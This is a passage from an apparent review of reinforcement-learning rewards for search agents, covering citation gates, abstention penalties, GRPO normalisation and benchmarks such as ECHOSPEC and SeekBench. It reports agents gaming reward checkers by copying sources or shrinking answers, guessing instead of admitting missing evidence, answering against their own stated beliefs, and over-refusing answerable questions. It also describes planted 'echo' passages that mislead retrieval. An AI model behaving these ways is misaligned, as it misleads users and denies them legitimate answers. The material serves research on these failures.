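| Correct, every claim supported | 0.98, 0.95, 0.92 | 3 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.475 − 0.0375 | 1.64 |
| Correct, trial result cited to the guideline | 0.98, 0.20, 0.98 | 2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.025 | −0.08 |
| Correct, two claims uncited | 0.98, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.0125 | −0.06 |
| Wrong, every claim supported | 0.98, 0.95, 0.92 | 3 | 0 + 0.2 + 0.475 − 0.0375 | 0.64 |

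The claim scores in the second run average 0.72. If the gate required only an average above 0.7, this run would pass and earn about 1.54, and the agent could offset a false statistic by adding easy sentences copied from a guideline. Requiring each claim to meet a minimum score prevents this.

It also makes every additional claim a risk, so the safest summary is very short. The gated agent's summaries weren't that short, since its overlap score of 82.6 requires covering at least 70% of the claims on the physicians' lists.

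Each search carries a penalty because a claim needs only one supporting result. Without the penalty, an agent could search many times and cite everything it found for each claim, to raise the chance that one result would pass. CaRR, by contrast, gives more reward for more supported facts and doesn't penalize extra searches. The penalty is only 0.0125 per search, and it made little difference. The share of uncited or unsupported claims was 4.7% with the penalty and 5.8% without it.

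A wrong answer with good support receives a much higher reward than a correct answer with one bad citation. Zhang and colleagues' agents got worse when evidence in wrong answers was rewarded, but the medical agent lost no accuracy, possibly because it already answered about 70% of its questions correctly after fine-tuning. Most groups of runs therefore probably included correct ones to learn from.

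### How much the gate adds

With all citation terms removed from the reward, 28.5% of claims were uncited or unsupported. Adding the support score F without the gate reduced this to 12.8%, and adding the gate reduced it to 4.7%. The support score produced the larger drop in percentage points, although Chen and colleagues emphasise the gate.

A gate can also fail if almost no run passes it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes this problem for the reverse gate, which rewards good behaviour only when the answer is right. The guide recommends doing supervised fine-tuning first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

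The medical agent's fine-tuning probably mattered a lot for this reason. After fine-tuning, 16.5% of claims still failed. If failures were independent, a summary with three claims would pass the gate 58% of the time, and one with ten claims only 16% of the time. When all eight runs in a group fail, their rewards differ only because of the relevance and number of their searches. Under GRPO, even a reward difference of 0.0125 could produce a large advantage for the run that searched least.

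In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained medical search agents without a gate. A judge model scored each step on how well the agent asked a clinical question, found evidence, appraised it, applied it to the patient, and reviewed the decision. They added these scores to the usual advantage for a correct answer. For a 1.7B model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 47.8%, compared with 41.0% with an outcome reward. For a 4B model, it was 61.2%, compared with 56.5%. The gains shrank to 1.1 and 2.1 points when the models had first gone through supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may also explain why the gated reward, which followed it, added so little accuracy.

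### When the checker is the target

As with CaRR, the main evaluation checks nearly the same thing as the reward, so the low failure rate is unsurprising. Chen and colleagues reduced this circularity by using different models for the reward and the evaluation. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave failure rates similar to those from GPT-5.5, at 32.5% for the outcome-only agent and 5.2% for the gated one. The entailment model used in training is less reliable. On 200 pairs annotated by people, it caught 84% of unsupported claims, and about one in eight of its flags was wrong.

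An agent can also satisfy a perfect checker by copying its sources. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 9B model to maximise the share of its sentences supported by the supplied passages. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100, but the share of copied words rose from 39% to 73%, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and fewer answers contained the expected facts. Penalising copying created another problem, because the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Pham and colleagues had more success with a reward for each sentence that is supported, not copied, and more informative than the question itself.

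Chen and colleagues looked for copying and found little. On a measure of word overlap between a sentence and its source, the gated agent scored 0.34, compared with 0.31 after fine-tuning. The measure may understate copying, since a sentence copied from a long passage can still have low overlap with the whole passage. Their reward also requires a correct answer, which probably discourages very short, empty summaries.

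All these results come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the medical agent answers exam questions that a model can often answer from memory. The effect may be weaker in fields where the model remembers less.

### A penalty based on the model's attention

Checking every claim with a second model takes time. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, instead estimate the risk of hallucination from the answering model's own activity. A language model processes text through many attention heads, components that each combine information from earlier words. The size of some heads' output tends to differ between true and false statements. A small network called a critic learns this difference from pairs of true and false answers to general questions, and then gives each new answer a risk H between 0 and 1. The reward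 is

R = F1 − 0.08 · H

This is far gentler than a gate, because an answer that perfectly matches the reference still earns 0.92 even at the maximum risk. The system also does not search for passages itself. Three adapted copies of one model rewrite the question, choose among supplied passages, and write the answer, and all three receive the same reward.

On RAGTruth, 21.2% of the answers from an 8B model contained an unsupported claim, compared with 32.0% for the best competing system. With two other base models, the rate fell by 5.6 and 3.3 points. These are rates per answer, so they aren't comparable with the medical agent's rates per claim.

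It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the critic. Jia and colleagues trained a version without it but report only its task scores, not its hallucination rate. In another test, they shuffled the risk scores among the answers, so the penalties no longer matched the answers. On RAGTruth, this still produced about half of the critic's gain in F1, although recall fell sharply.

The critic is also a weak detector, with an AUC of 0.76 on new pairs of true and false answers. It learned to recognise false statements in general rather than to check whether a passage supports a claim. In one example, the model was asked why a Russian grand duke's wife died, and none of the selected passages gave the cause. The model answered "not mentioned", but the critic rated this as high risk and the model was penalised.

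## Guessing when the evidence is missing or merely repeated

When an agent can't find an answer, it should tell the user so. But most benchmarks and outcome rewards score that admission the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading is a major reason language models still state falsehoods after training.

If a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, a refusal always scores 0. An answer with any chance of being right has an expected score above 0, so refusing is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of grading.

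The same arithmetic applies to an outcome reward. Under GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1, a refusal never gets a positive advantage, while a guess sometimes does. Access to search doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected reward than refusing when a search fails.

Kalai and colleagues trace the first errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Some facts, like most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Later training does little to remove this habit of guessing because answers are graded only as right or wrong.

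### When is a guess worth making?

Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −L. If the agent's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

This is above 0, the score for refusing, only if p > L/(1 + L). The table applies the rule to an agent that is 60% sure the river in the lighthouse question is the Sorrel.

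| Penalty L | Answer only if p exceeds | Expected score at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 3/4 | −0.6 | Refuse |

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model knows how sure it needs to be. For a threshold t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t). (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

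A reward for refusing has the same effect as a penalty for being wrong. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal r, the agent should answer only if its probability of being right, p, is greater than r. A refusal reward of 0.5 therefore sets the same threshold as a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer when refusing scores 0.

The threshold is the best rule for an agent that knows its own chances of being right. Training may not teach a model to estimate those chances, and some training methods distort the rule.

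### How training removes refusals

Unanswerable questions make the loss of refusals easy to measure. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) used a language model to remove or blur a condition in competition maths problems. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, which leaves an average of 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", it could also be 21, 37 or 40. A model trained by reinforcement learning assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

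With every question, Shi and colleagues instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before reinforcement learning and 8% afterwards. Refusals also fell in the other three models. The training used PPO, so the effect isn't specific to GRPO.

They then replaced 10% of the training questions with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing these. The refusal rate on the word problems rose to 85%, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 90% to 85%. The model also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions in another test, although it had trained only on maths. However, all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the model may also refuse many factual questions it could have answered.

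Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this remedy on search agents in *To Answer or to Abstain*, and the results were much less predictable. They made 30% of the training questions unanswerable. An agent that went straight into reinforcement learning refused 52% of ordinary test questions, and its accuracy was 30.5%, compared with 47.2% when trained without the unanswerable questions. An agent given supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning refused only 1.8%.

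### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, compared six ordinary models with six related models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three benchmarks. But four of the six reasoning models learned by imitating R1's reasoning, with no reinforcement learning of their own, so the comparison is better evidence about long reasoning than about rewards.

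Li and Ng give three reasons why an outcome reward could cause hallucinations:

- If right answers are rare, the training signal is erratic. When one attempt in 100 succeeds, the variance of the update from a single attempt is 99 times the square of its average.
- To find those rare answers, the model has to keep producing varied text, much of it false.
- A model that gives the same wrong answer every time always gets a reward of 0, so it has no signal to change.

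These arguments better explain why training may fail to remove false statements than why it would add new ones. In a sample of 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 got wrong, most of R1's errors came from a faulty reasoning step. Li and Ng therefore add a reward that checks each sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce hallucination if the reward measures it. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026), a reasoning model trained with a reward for factual accuracy had a hallucination rate 23.1 percentage points lower on average across six benchmarks of long answers.

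### Deleting the passage that contains the answer

A search agent needs to refuse to answer when the evidence is missing from what it can search, even if an answer exists. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested this in *ECHOSPEC* with 1,114 multi-hop questions, each with a known Wikipedia passage that states the answer. They used the same setup as Search-R1, with 21 million passages, three results per search and at most four searches. Their software could hide the decisive passage and any related passages that gave the answer away.

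When the passage was hidden and the prompt allowed abstaining, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of the questions. Yang and colleagues then trained it with Search-R1's exact-match reward. Within 100 steps, abstention fell to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs.

The untrained model wasn't especially good at noticing missing evidence, though. All the models in this test abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the passage was hidden than when it was available. So most of the refusals that training removed probably came from general caution, and in some of those cases the agent could have found the answer.

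The prompt also strongly affects how often agents abstain. Seven published agents abstained on at most 0.2% of the questions when Yang and colleagues used the agents' own prompts, which mostly don't mention refusing. With a prompt that allowed refusal, Search-R1 abstained on 36.6% of the questions when the passage was hidden and 30.2% when it was available. So Search-R1 could still refuse, but its refusals hardly depended on whether the question was answerable.

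### Eight copies of a false claim

On the open web, many pages may repeat a claim that comes from a single source, or from none. Yang and colleagues imitated this by adding "echoes", short passages that state an answer without support. For each question, a language model wrote up to eight paraphrases of the same false claim, while the decisive passage stayed in the collection.

One question asks when the person for whom William Flannery was an architect entered the publishing business. That person was William Randolph Hearst, who entered it in 1887, but eight echoes gave the year as 1890. Search-R1 searched once for Flannery, got three results that were all echoes, and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

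Yang and colleagues took the questions that each agent had answered correctly without echoes and counted how often it switched to the false answer when echoes were added. Eight echoes overturned 58% to 73% of these answers across five untrained models and seven published agents. A single echo overturned 29% to 48% across three untrained Qwen models and Search-R1. Larger models were no more resistant, since eight echoes overturned 61% of the correct answers for the 7B Qwen model and 63% for the 32B one.

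Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes agents more susceptible, but their evidence is mixed. Search-R1 switched answers on 66% of its questions, five points more than its base model. Those percentages come from only about 300 and 200 questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. In their main results, two of the published agents were about as susceptible as the untrained 7B model. Exact-match training lowered the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 70.0% to 66.7%.

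### How echoes keep the evidence out of view

Echoes seem to work mainly by ending the search, because the agent stops once a passage gives it an answer. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question without echoes and about 1.9 with eight, whether the echoes stated the true answer or a false one.

The next table covers the questions that each agent answered correctly without echoes. It groups them by whether the agent retrieved the decisive passage when echoes were present. Each cell shows the change from one echo to eight. The last agent's training included a small penalty for wrong answers.

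| Agent (Qwen2.5-7B) | Retrieved the passage | Switched, passage retrieved | Switched, passage not retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6% → 20.1% | 39.2% → 30.8% | 52.2% → 69.7% |
| Exact-match reward | 72.0% → 31.2% | 27.0% → 33.7% | 56.8% → 81.9% |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 65.4% → 22.1% | 31.2% → 24.5% | 66.3% → 84.5% |

Extra echoes hardly affected agents that had the passage, but greatly reduced the chance that an agent would find it. Yang and colleagues conclude that search agents weigh evidence well once they have it but are weak at finding it.

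Agents that had retrieved the passage still switched to the false answer about 30% of the time, and the runs that found it may have been the easier ones. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to make at least three searches, it retrieved the passage in 29.5% of runs with eight echoes, up from 13.3%, but it gave the right answer in only 11.0% of them. Nearly two thirds of the runs that found the evidence still failed. Search-R1 used some of the extra searches only to look for confirmation of the false answer. In one run on a different question, the echoes named the wrong songwriter, and Search-R1 used its second search to look up that songwriter.

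The table also shows a benefit of reinforcement learning, since the agent trained with the exact-match reward found the passage more often than the untrained model at every number of echoes. This is consistent with SeekBench, a benchmark on which reinforcement learning reduced premature answers. But an agent can search more after training and still stop too soon.

### Why GRPO cancels the penalty

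GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which interferes with using a penalty for wrong answers to bring refusals back.

Suppose that none of the eight runs on a question finds the right answer. Two abstain and score 0, and six give wrong answers and score −L each. The mean is −0.75L, and the standard deviation is L · √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.43L. The advantages are

abstaining: (0 + 0.75L) / 0.43L ≈ +1.73

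wrong answer: (−L + 0.75L) / 0.43L ≈ −0.58

L appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Penalties of 0.1 and 3 therefore push the agent equally hard towards abstaining, although they imply thresholds of 9% and 75%.

The size of the penalty still matters in groups with a right answer. If one run is right, two abstain and five are wrong, the abstaining runs get an advantage of −0.18 with L = 0.1 and +1.07 with L = 3. But on hard questions, where most groups contain no right answer, even a tiny penalty pushes the agent strongly towards abstaining. When Yang and colleagues trained with L = 0.1 and ordinary GRPO, the agent was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

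The solution is to subtract the mean and leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. The abstaining runs in the first example then get +0.075 with L = 0.1 and +2.25 with L = 3, so the size of the penalty matters again.

A reward for refusing has the same problem under ordinary GRPO. Zhang, Fan and colleagues gave refusals a fixed reward of 0.05, which should make an agent refuse only if its chance of being right is below 5%. An agent trained this way without prior fine-tuning refused 99.9% of the test questions. They also divide advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, which probably explains much of the excess refusal.

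### A different refusal reward for each question

Their own method, AWA-RL (Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning), sets the refusal reward separately for each question. An agent that never abstains first attempts the question several times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, with a minimum of 0.05, the reward for refusing is

r = 1 − p^γ

The exponent γ, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and lower values reduce the reward for refusing. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns 0.45 on a question the agent almost always gets wrong (p = 0.05) and 0.13 on one it gets right half the time.

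The method then adjusts r during training. If the agent refuses more often than these estimates predict, r falls and can become negative. Letting r become negative probably prevents the collapse, because in a group with no right answers, a refusal gets a positive advantage whenever r is above 0, however small, and a negative one when r is below 0.

The table shows averages over three sets of multi-hop questions for agents that went through fine-tuning first.

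| Reward for refusing | Correct, of all questions | Refused | Correct, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

AWA-RL made the agent's answers more reliable at a cost of 2.3 points of accuracy, less than half the cost of the fixed reward.

The released agent did much worse in the tests by Yang and colleagues. It never abstained when the decisive passage was hidden, and it refused at most 1.1% of ordinary questions. On one of the two test sets, about 60% of its runs with the passage hidden ended with a request for a fifth search, although the limit was four. Its training had allowed 20 turns. Doubling the search limit raised abstention only to about 0.5%. The agent's developers may have released a version that rarely refuses, or the agent may depend on conditions that the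 tests didn't reproduce.

### Training an agent to search past the echoes

An agent cannot learn from any of these rewards how to get past search results that merely repeat each other. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs, and untrained models rarely keep searching once they have an answer. Yang and colleagues therefore begin their proposed remedy, EchoSpec, with imitation learning.

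Yang and colleagues run a 32B model on training questions, using collections with added echoes or deleted passages. A note in the model's prompt lists the articles that lead to the answer and instructs it to look up the people and things in the question rather than the claimed answer. They keep the runs in which the model finds the decisive passage and answers correctly, or abstains after at least three searches when the passage is missing. From these, they discard any run in which the model looks up an article before a retrieved passage has mentioned it, or in which it mentions the note. They then train the smaller agent on the remaining 3,582 runs, with the note removed.

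The second stage is reinforcement learning, without the division by the standard deviation. The agent trains on the original collection and on altered versions of it. Some versions contain true echoes worded like the false ones, so the agent can't just learn to distrust that wording. In others, the decisive passage contains a different answer, which the agent should report.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
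| Right answer, decisive passage retrieved | 1 |
| Right answer, decisive passage not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Abstains, passage deleted | 1 |
| Abstains, passage available | 0 |
| Anything else | −0.1 |

The agent can also earn a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the decisive passage and the articles that lead to it. The bonus is the same whether the agent answers or abstains, so it encourages searching without changing the threshold for answering.

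That threshold is low. With L = 0.1, an agent that has the decisive passage should answer if its chance of being right exceeds 0.1/1.1, or 9%. If the passage exists but the agent hasn't found it, a right answer earns only 0.25, which raises the threshold to 0.1/0.35, or 29%. But the agent can't be sure that the passage exists, and abstaining earns a full point if it doesn't, so an agent that finds nothing has even more reason to abstain.

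On the Flannery question, the EchoSpec agent also saw echoes in its first search, but the same results included Flannery's article, which names Hearst. The agent searched for Hearst twice and found 1887.

### What EchoSpec improved

The table compares agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. The first four columns of figures come from the echo and deletion tests, and the last two from seven ordinary question sets.

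| | Switched, eight echoes | Found passage, eight echoes | Correct, eight echoes | Abstained, passage deleted | Correct, of all | Correct, of answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% | 28.8% | 41.1% |
| Exact-match reward | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Penalty only | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% | 34.9% | 47.1% |

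The penalty by itself restored many of the refusals but did not help the agent resist echoes. When Yang and colleagues removed only the penalty from EchoSpec, the agent still resisted echoes but abstained on only 20.6% of the questions with deleted passages. So the penalty mainly controls guessing, and resistance to echoes has to come from how the agent searches.

Imitation alone reduced the share of switched answers to 47.2%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 28.9%. The imitation stage depends heavily on the stronger teacher. When the 7B model generated its own examples, the final agent switched on 51.5% of questions. Removing the search bonus or the lower reward for answers without the passage made little difference to the main results.

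TrustRAG, a simpler defence, did better only at reducing switching. It groups similar passages and discards suspicious clusters, which reduced switching in the untrained model to 22.8%. But it can't retrieve what the agent never searched for, and the model still answered only 9.4% of the questions correctly. It also discards repeated passages that are true. Combining TrustRAG with EchoSpec reduced switching to 12.8% and raised accuracy under eight echoes to 19.0%.

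### Refusing too often, and at the wrong times

EchoSpec abstained on 37.6% of the questions when the decisive passage was deleted, but also on 27.8% when it was available. That gap of about 10 points is hardly better than the untrained model's. The gap was much larger for the version based on Llama-3.1-8B, which abstained on 52.5% without the passage and 25.0% with it, but that result comes from a single training run.

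The agent missed some correct answers by refusing. On the ordinary question sets, Search-R1 correctly answered 22% of the questions that EchoSpec refused. Whether those refusals were mistakes depends on the penalty L. With L = 1 or L = 3, an agent with a 22% chance of being right should refuse. With L = 0.1, it should answer if it has found the decisive passage. If it hasn't, the right choice is less clear.

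Even after this training, the agent missed the decisive passage in about three quarters of runs with eight echoes, and it answered only one question in six correctly. Some of what it learned was also specific to the echoes in its training, which came from one language model. It switched on 19.0% of the questions when the same model wrote new echoes, and on 38.8% when a different model, Phi-4, wrote them. Most of the difference arose in runs that missed the decisive passage, where the agent abstained half as often with the unfamiliar echoes (15.2%, compared with 30.6%).

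The test is also artificial because, with three results per search, eight echoes can fill the first two pages of results and most of a third. A web search engine returns more results and may remove duplicates, but its results also include pages that people have written to rank highly. EchoSpec's search tool partly limits duplicates by never returning a passage twice in the same run. Turning this off raised the share of switched answers only slightly, to 31.6%.

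### How often leading models guess

The agents in these experiments are small. The testing firm Artificial Analysis regularly publishes figures on guessing by the largest commercial models, using a benchmark described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong.

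The benchmark does not allow search or other tools, so its results show how often a model guesses when its memory fails, but not what it would do after an unsuccessful search.

The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50%, it gives wrong answers to 20% of all questions.

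The table gives results that Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 guessed more often on the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer correctly than either, yet it also gave fewer wrong answers because it usually refused to answer.

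A low rate doesn't make a model useful, since a model that refuses everything would have a rate of 0. At one point in 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, from a model with only a billion parameters.

The benchmark's overall score therefore reflects both knowledge and guessing. It is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones (the L = 1 rule), so a guess helps only if it is more likely right than wrong. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The highest score was 4.8 then, and it had reached 44 by the time GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in 2026. In the same Artificial Analysis ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort answered 67% of the questions correctly and scored 43. If the firm still calculates the score the same way, the model got about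 24% of the questions wrong, so it guessed on nearly three quarters of those it didn't answer correctly.

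## Whether agents can tell when they have enough evidence

To refuse at the right moment, an agent has to judge whether it has found enough evidence. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, which measures this judgment turn by turn. Its main result is that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered without good evidence much less often than an untrained model did. This seems to contradict the loss of refusals that Yang and colleagues found.

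### Scoring the evidence at each turn

Shao and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent, both with a plain prompt and with few-shot prompting (a few worked examples in the prompt). They compared it with four agents trained by reinforcement learning: Search-R1, ReSearch, DeepResearcher and ASearcher. The runs on seven question sets produced 28,493 trajectories, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled each step. On a sample of 190 trajectories, its agreement with human experts was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 between the experts themselves.

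Every search result gets two yes-or-no labels. A result is clear if it deals with one subject without ambiguity, and sufficient if it seems to contain the answer. The evidence state is the number of "yes" labels, so 0 means poor evidence, 1 partial and 2 good.

However, "sufficient" here means sufficient to answer the agent's search query, not the user's question. If the lighthouse agent searches for the architect and a snippet names Morrow, the state is 2, even though the agent knows nothing yet about the town or the river. If a run contains even one such result, SeekBench doesn't count the agent as having answered without good evidence, so it probably undercounts premature answers on multi-hop questions.

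The first two columns of the table give percentages of all trajectories.

| | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but never answered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Few-shot prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Reinforcement learning, all four | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
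| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

All four trained agents answered without good evidence less often than the untrained model did, even when the untrained model was given worked examples. But giving the untrained model those examples produced 12 of the 28 points of improvement. The rise in unanswered questions comes mostly from Search-R1. Some of its unanswered runs may be refusals, and others may have run out of turns or broken the answer format. Shao and colleagues don't separate these cases.

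### Why the calibration error barely moved

The calibration error is supposed to combine both kinds of mistake. For one run, it is

CE = Σ_k P(k) · |P(answer | k) − ideal(k)|

where P(k) is the share of the run's turns in evidence state k, P(answer | k) is the share of those turns on which the agent answered, and the ideal is 1 for good evidence and 0 otherwise.

This formula can give a careful agent a higher error than one that guesses, because an agent answers only once. In the lighthouse example, the careful run makes three good searches and then answers. If the last turn also counts as good, the agent answers on one of four good turns, for an error of 0.75. The run with the lucky guess answers on one of two good turns, for an error of 0.5. An agent that searches nine times, finds nothing good and guesses on the tenth turn has an error of only 0.1. The small drop from 0.329 to 0.309 is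 therefore very weak evidence that the agents' judgment improved.

The evidence labels were related to accuracy. The trained agents' answers were correct 31.6% of the time when the evidence was labeled good and 8.4% when it was labeled poor. But about two thirds of the answers with evidence labeled good were still wrong, perhaps partly because the evidence settled only one hop of the question.

### Worse grounding, or more planning?

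SeekBench also measures how many of an agent's reasoning steps are grounded, meaning that the retrieved text directly supports every factual statement in the step. The few-shot model scored highest, at 0.27, ahead of all four trained agents. Search-R1 scored 0.08. Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning fails to teach agents to reason from evidence.

The scoring rules weaken this conclusion. A step that contains only a plan, such as "I need to find out where Morrow came from", counts as ungrounded because it states no facts. Reasoning before the first search can't be grounded either. Of the steps in which Search-R1 drew conclusions from its search results, 63% were grounded, compared with 56% for ASearcher. Since Search-R1's overall score is only 8%, such steps can make up no more than about an eighth of its reasoning. Its low score may mostly reflect how much of its text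 is planning, so it doesn't measure how often Search-R1 makes unsupported claims.

In another experiment, one agent searched and a different one wrote the answer from the first agent's trajectory. When Search-R1 answered from what the untrained model had found, the F1 score rose by 3.5 points. The gap between the two agents was 5.8 points, so more than half of Search-R1's advantage may come from making better use of the same evidence. This doesn't fit well with the idea that training made it worse at reasoning from evidence.

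One of the paper's own cases shows how hard these judgments are. A ReSearch agent was asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. The correct answer is Paddy Doherty, who won in 2011, when Channel 5 took over the programme. The agent found a passage stating that Jack Dee won the first series in 2001, but that series was on Channel 4 and the BBC. It kept searching to clarify which series the question meant, then eventually answered "Jack Dee". Shao and colleagues count this as a correct answer reached through ungrounded reasoning, although the answer is wrong. The agent was right to question which series was meant, but it should have settled this before answering.

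### The source of a much higher figure

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark for agents that write software documentation, cites SeekBench for a far worse result. It reports that SeekBench's trained agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of trajectories.

An appendix of the SeekBench paper gives a figure of 76.5% without a formula, and it seems to conflict with the 35.3% in the main results. The appendix compares runs that had already found good evidence with runs that had not, so 76.5% may be the share of runs that answered among those that never found good evidence. The two figures would then agree if about 46% of all runs never found it (0.353/0.765 ≈ 0.46), but this is a guess. The 35.3% is the better number to cite because the paper defines it.

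### Can agents become less premature and less willing to refuse?

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B lost most of its refusals after training with an exact-match reward. SeekBench's untrained model is the same size and from the same family, and both studies include Search-R1, so different base models probably explain little of the conflict.

Permission to abstain explains more. Yang and colleagues measured the loss with a prompt that allowed refusal, and Search-R1 almost never refused without one. SeekBench doesn't report explicit refusals, and its question filter removes some questions that an agent would be right to refuse. Shao and colleagues dropped questions on which an agent got full credit for a speculative answer while GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer and gave a good reason. One was "Who developed the CPU?", to which an agent might confidently answer "John von Neumann".

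The definitions probably matter most. The share of runs that end in an answer without good evidence is the product of two numbers:

P(no good evidence) × P(answer | no good evidence)

Suppose an untrained agent fails to find good evidence on 70% of questions and answers 90% of those anyway. It then answers 63% of all questions without good evidence. If, after training, it fails to find good evidence on only 36% of questions but answers 98% of those, the overall rate falls to 35%. The agent has improved a lot by SeekBench's measure, although it now hardly ever refuses to answer when it lacks good evidence. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be quite different.

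The agents' lower answer rate in every evidence state doesn't settle whether they can tell when they have enough evidence, because SeekBench calculates this rate per turn. An agent that takes more turns has a lower rate even if it always answers in the end.

The two findings are compatible. Outcome rewards seem to make small agents better at finding evidence, as Yang and colleagues also saw in their tests with repeated false claims. But they also make the agents more willing to answer when the evidence isn't there. This makes the agents more reliable on questions their search tool can answer, but more dangerous on questions it can't.

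### Comparing what an agent writes with what it does

An agent that answers too early may wrongly think it has enough evidence, or it may recognise that it doesn't and answer anyway. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases in simulated tasks where a program can calculate exactly what the evidence shows.

In one task, an agent must find a red cylinder hidden under one of four cups. It can lift a cup or name its answer. Before each action, it writes a "belief line" that lists the answers it still considers possible. The simulator calculates the exact probability of each location θ from the starting probabilities p₀ and the observations o that followed the agent's actions a:

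b(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) · Π p(o_s | θ, a₁, …, a_s)

In these tasks, the calculation just means crossing out the locations the agent has ruled out. For example, after the agent lifts cups 1 and 3 without success, cups 2 and 4 each have a 1/2 probability of being correct. Sin and colleagues call the evidence sufficient when the most likely answer reaches a probability of 0.95.

They tested three vision-language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on games like this one, on puzzles where the agent sees a picture through a small moving window, and on robot tasks in simulated kitchens. The prompts told the models to answer only once the evidence identified the answer. But before training, the models answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own belief line listed several possibilities, depending on which of nine combinations of model and benchmark was tested. Many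 of the premature answers, though not all, therefore came from agents that had just listed more than one possible answer.

### Rewarding the decision to continue

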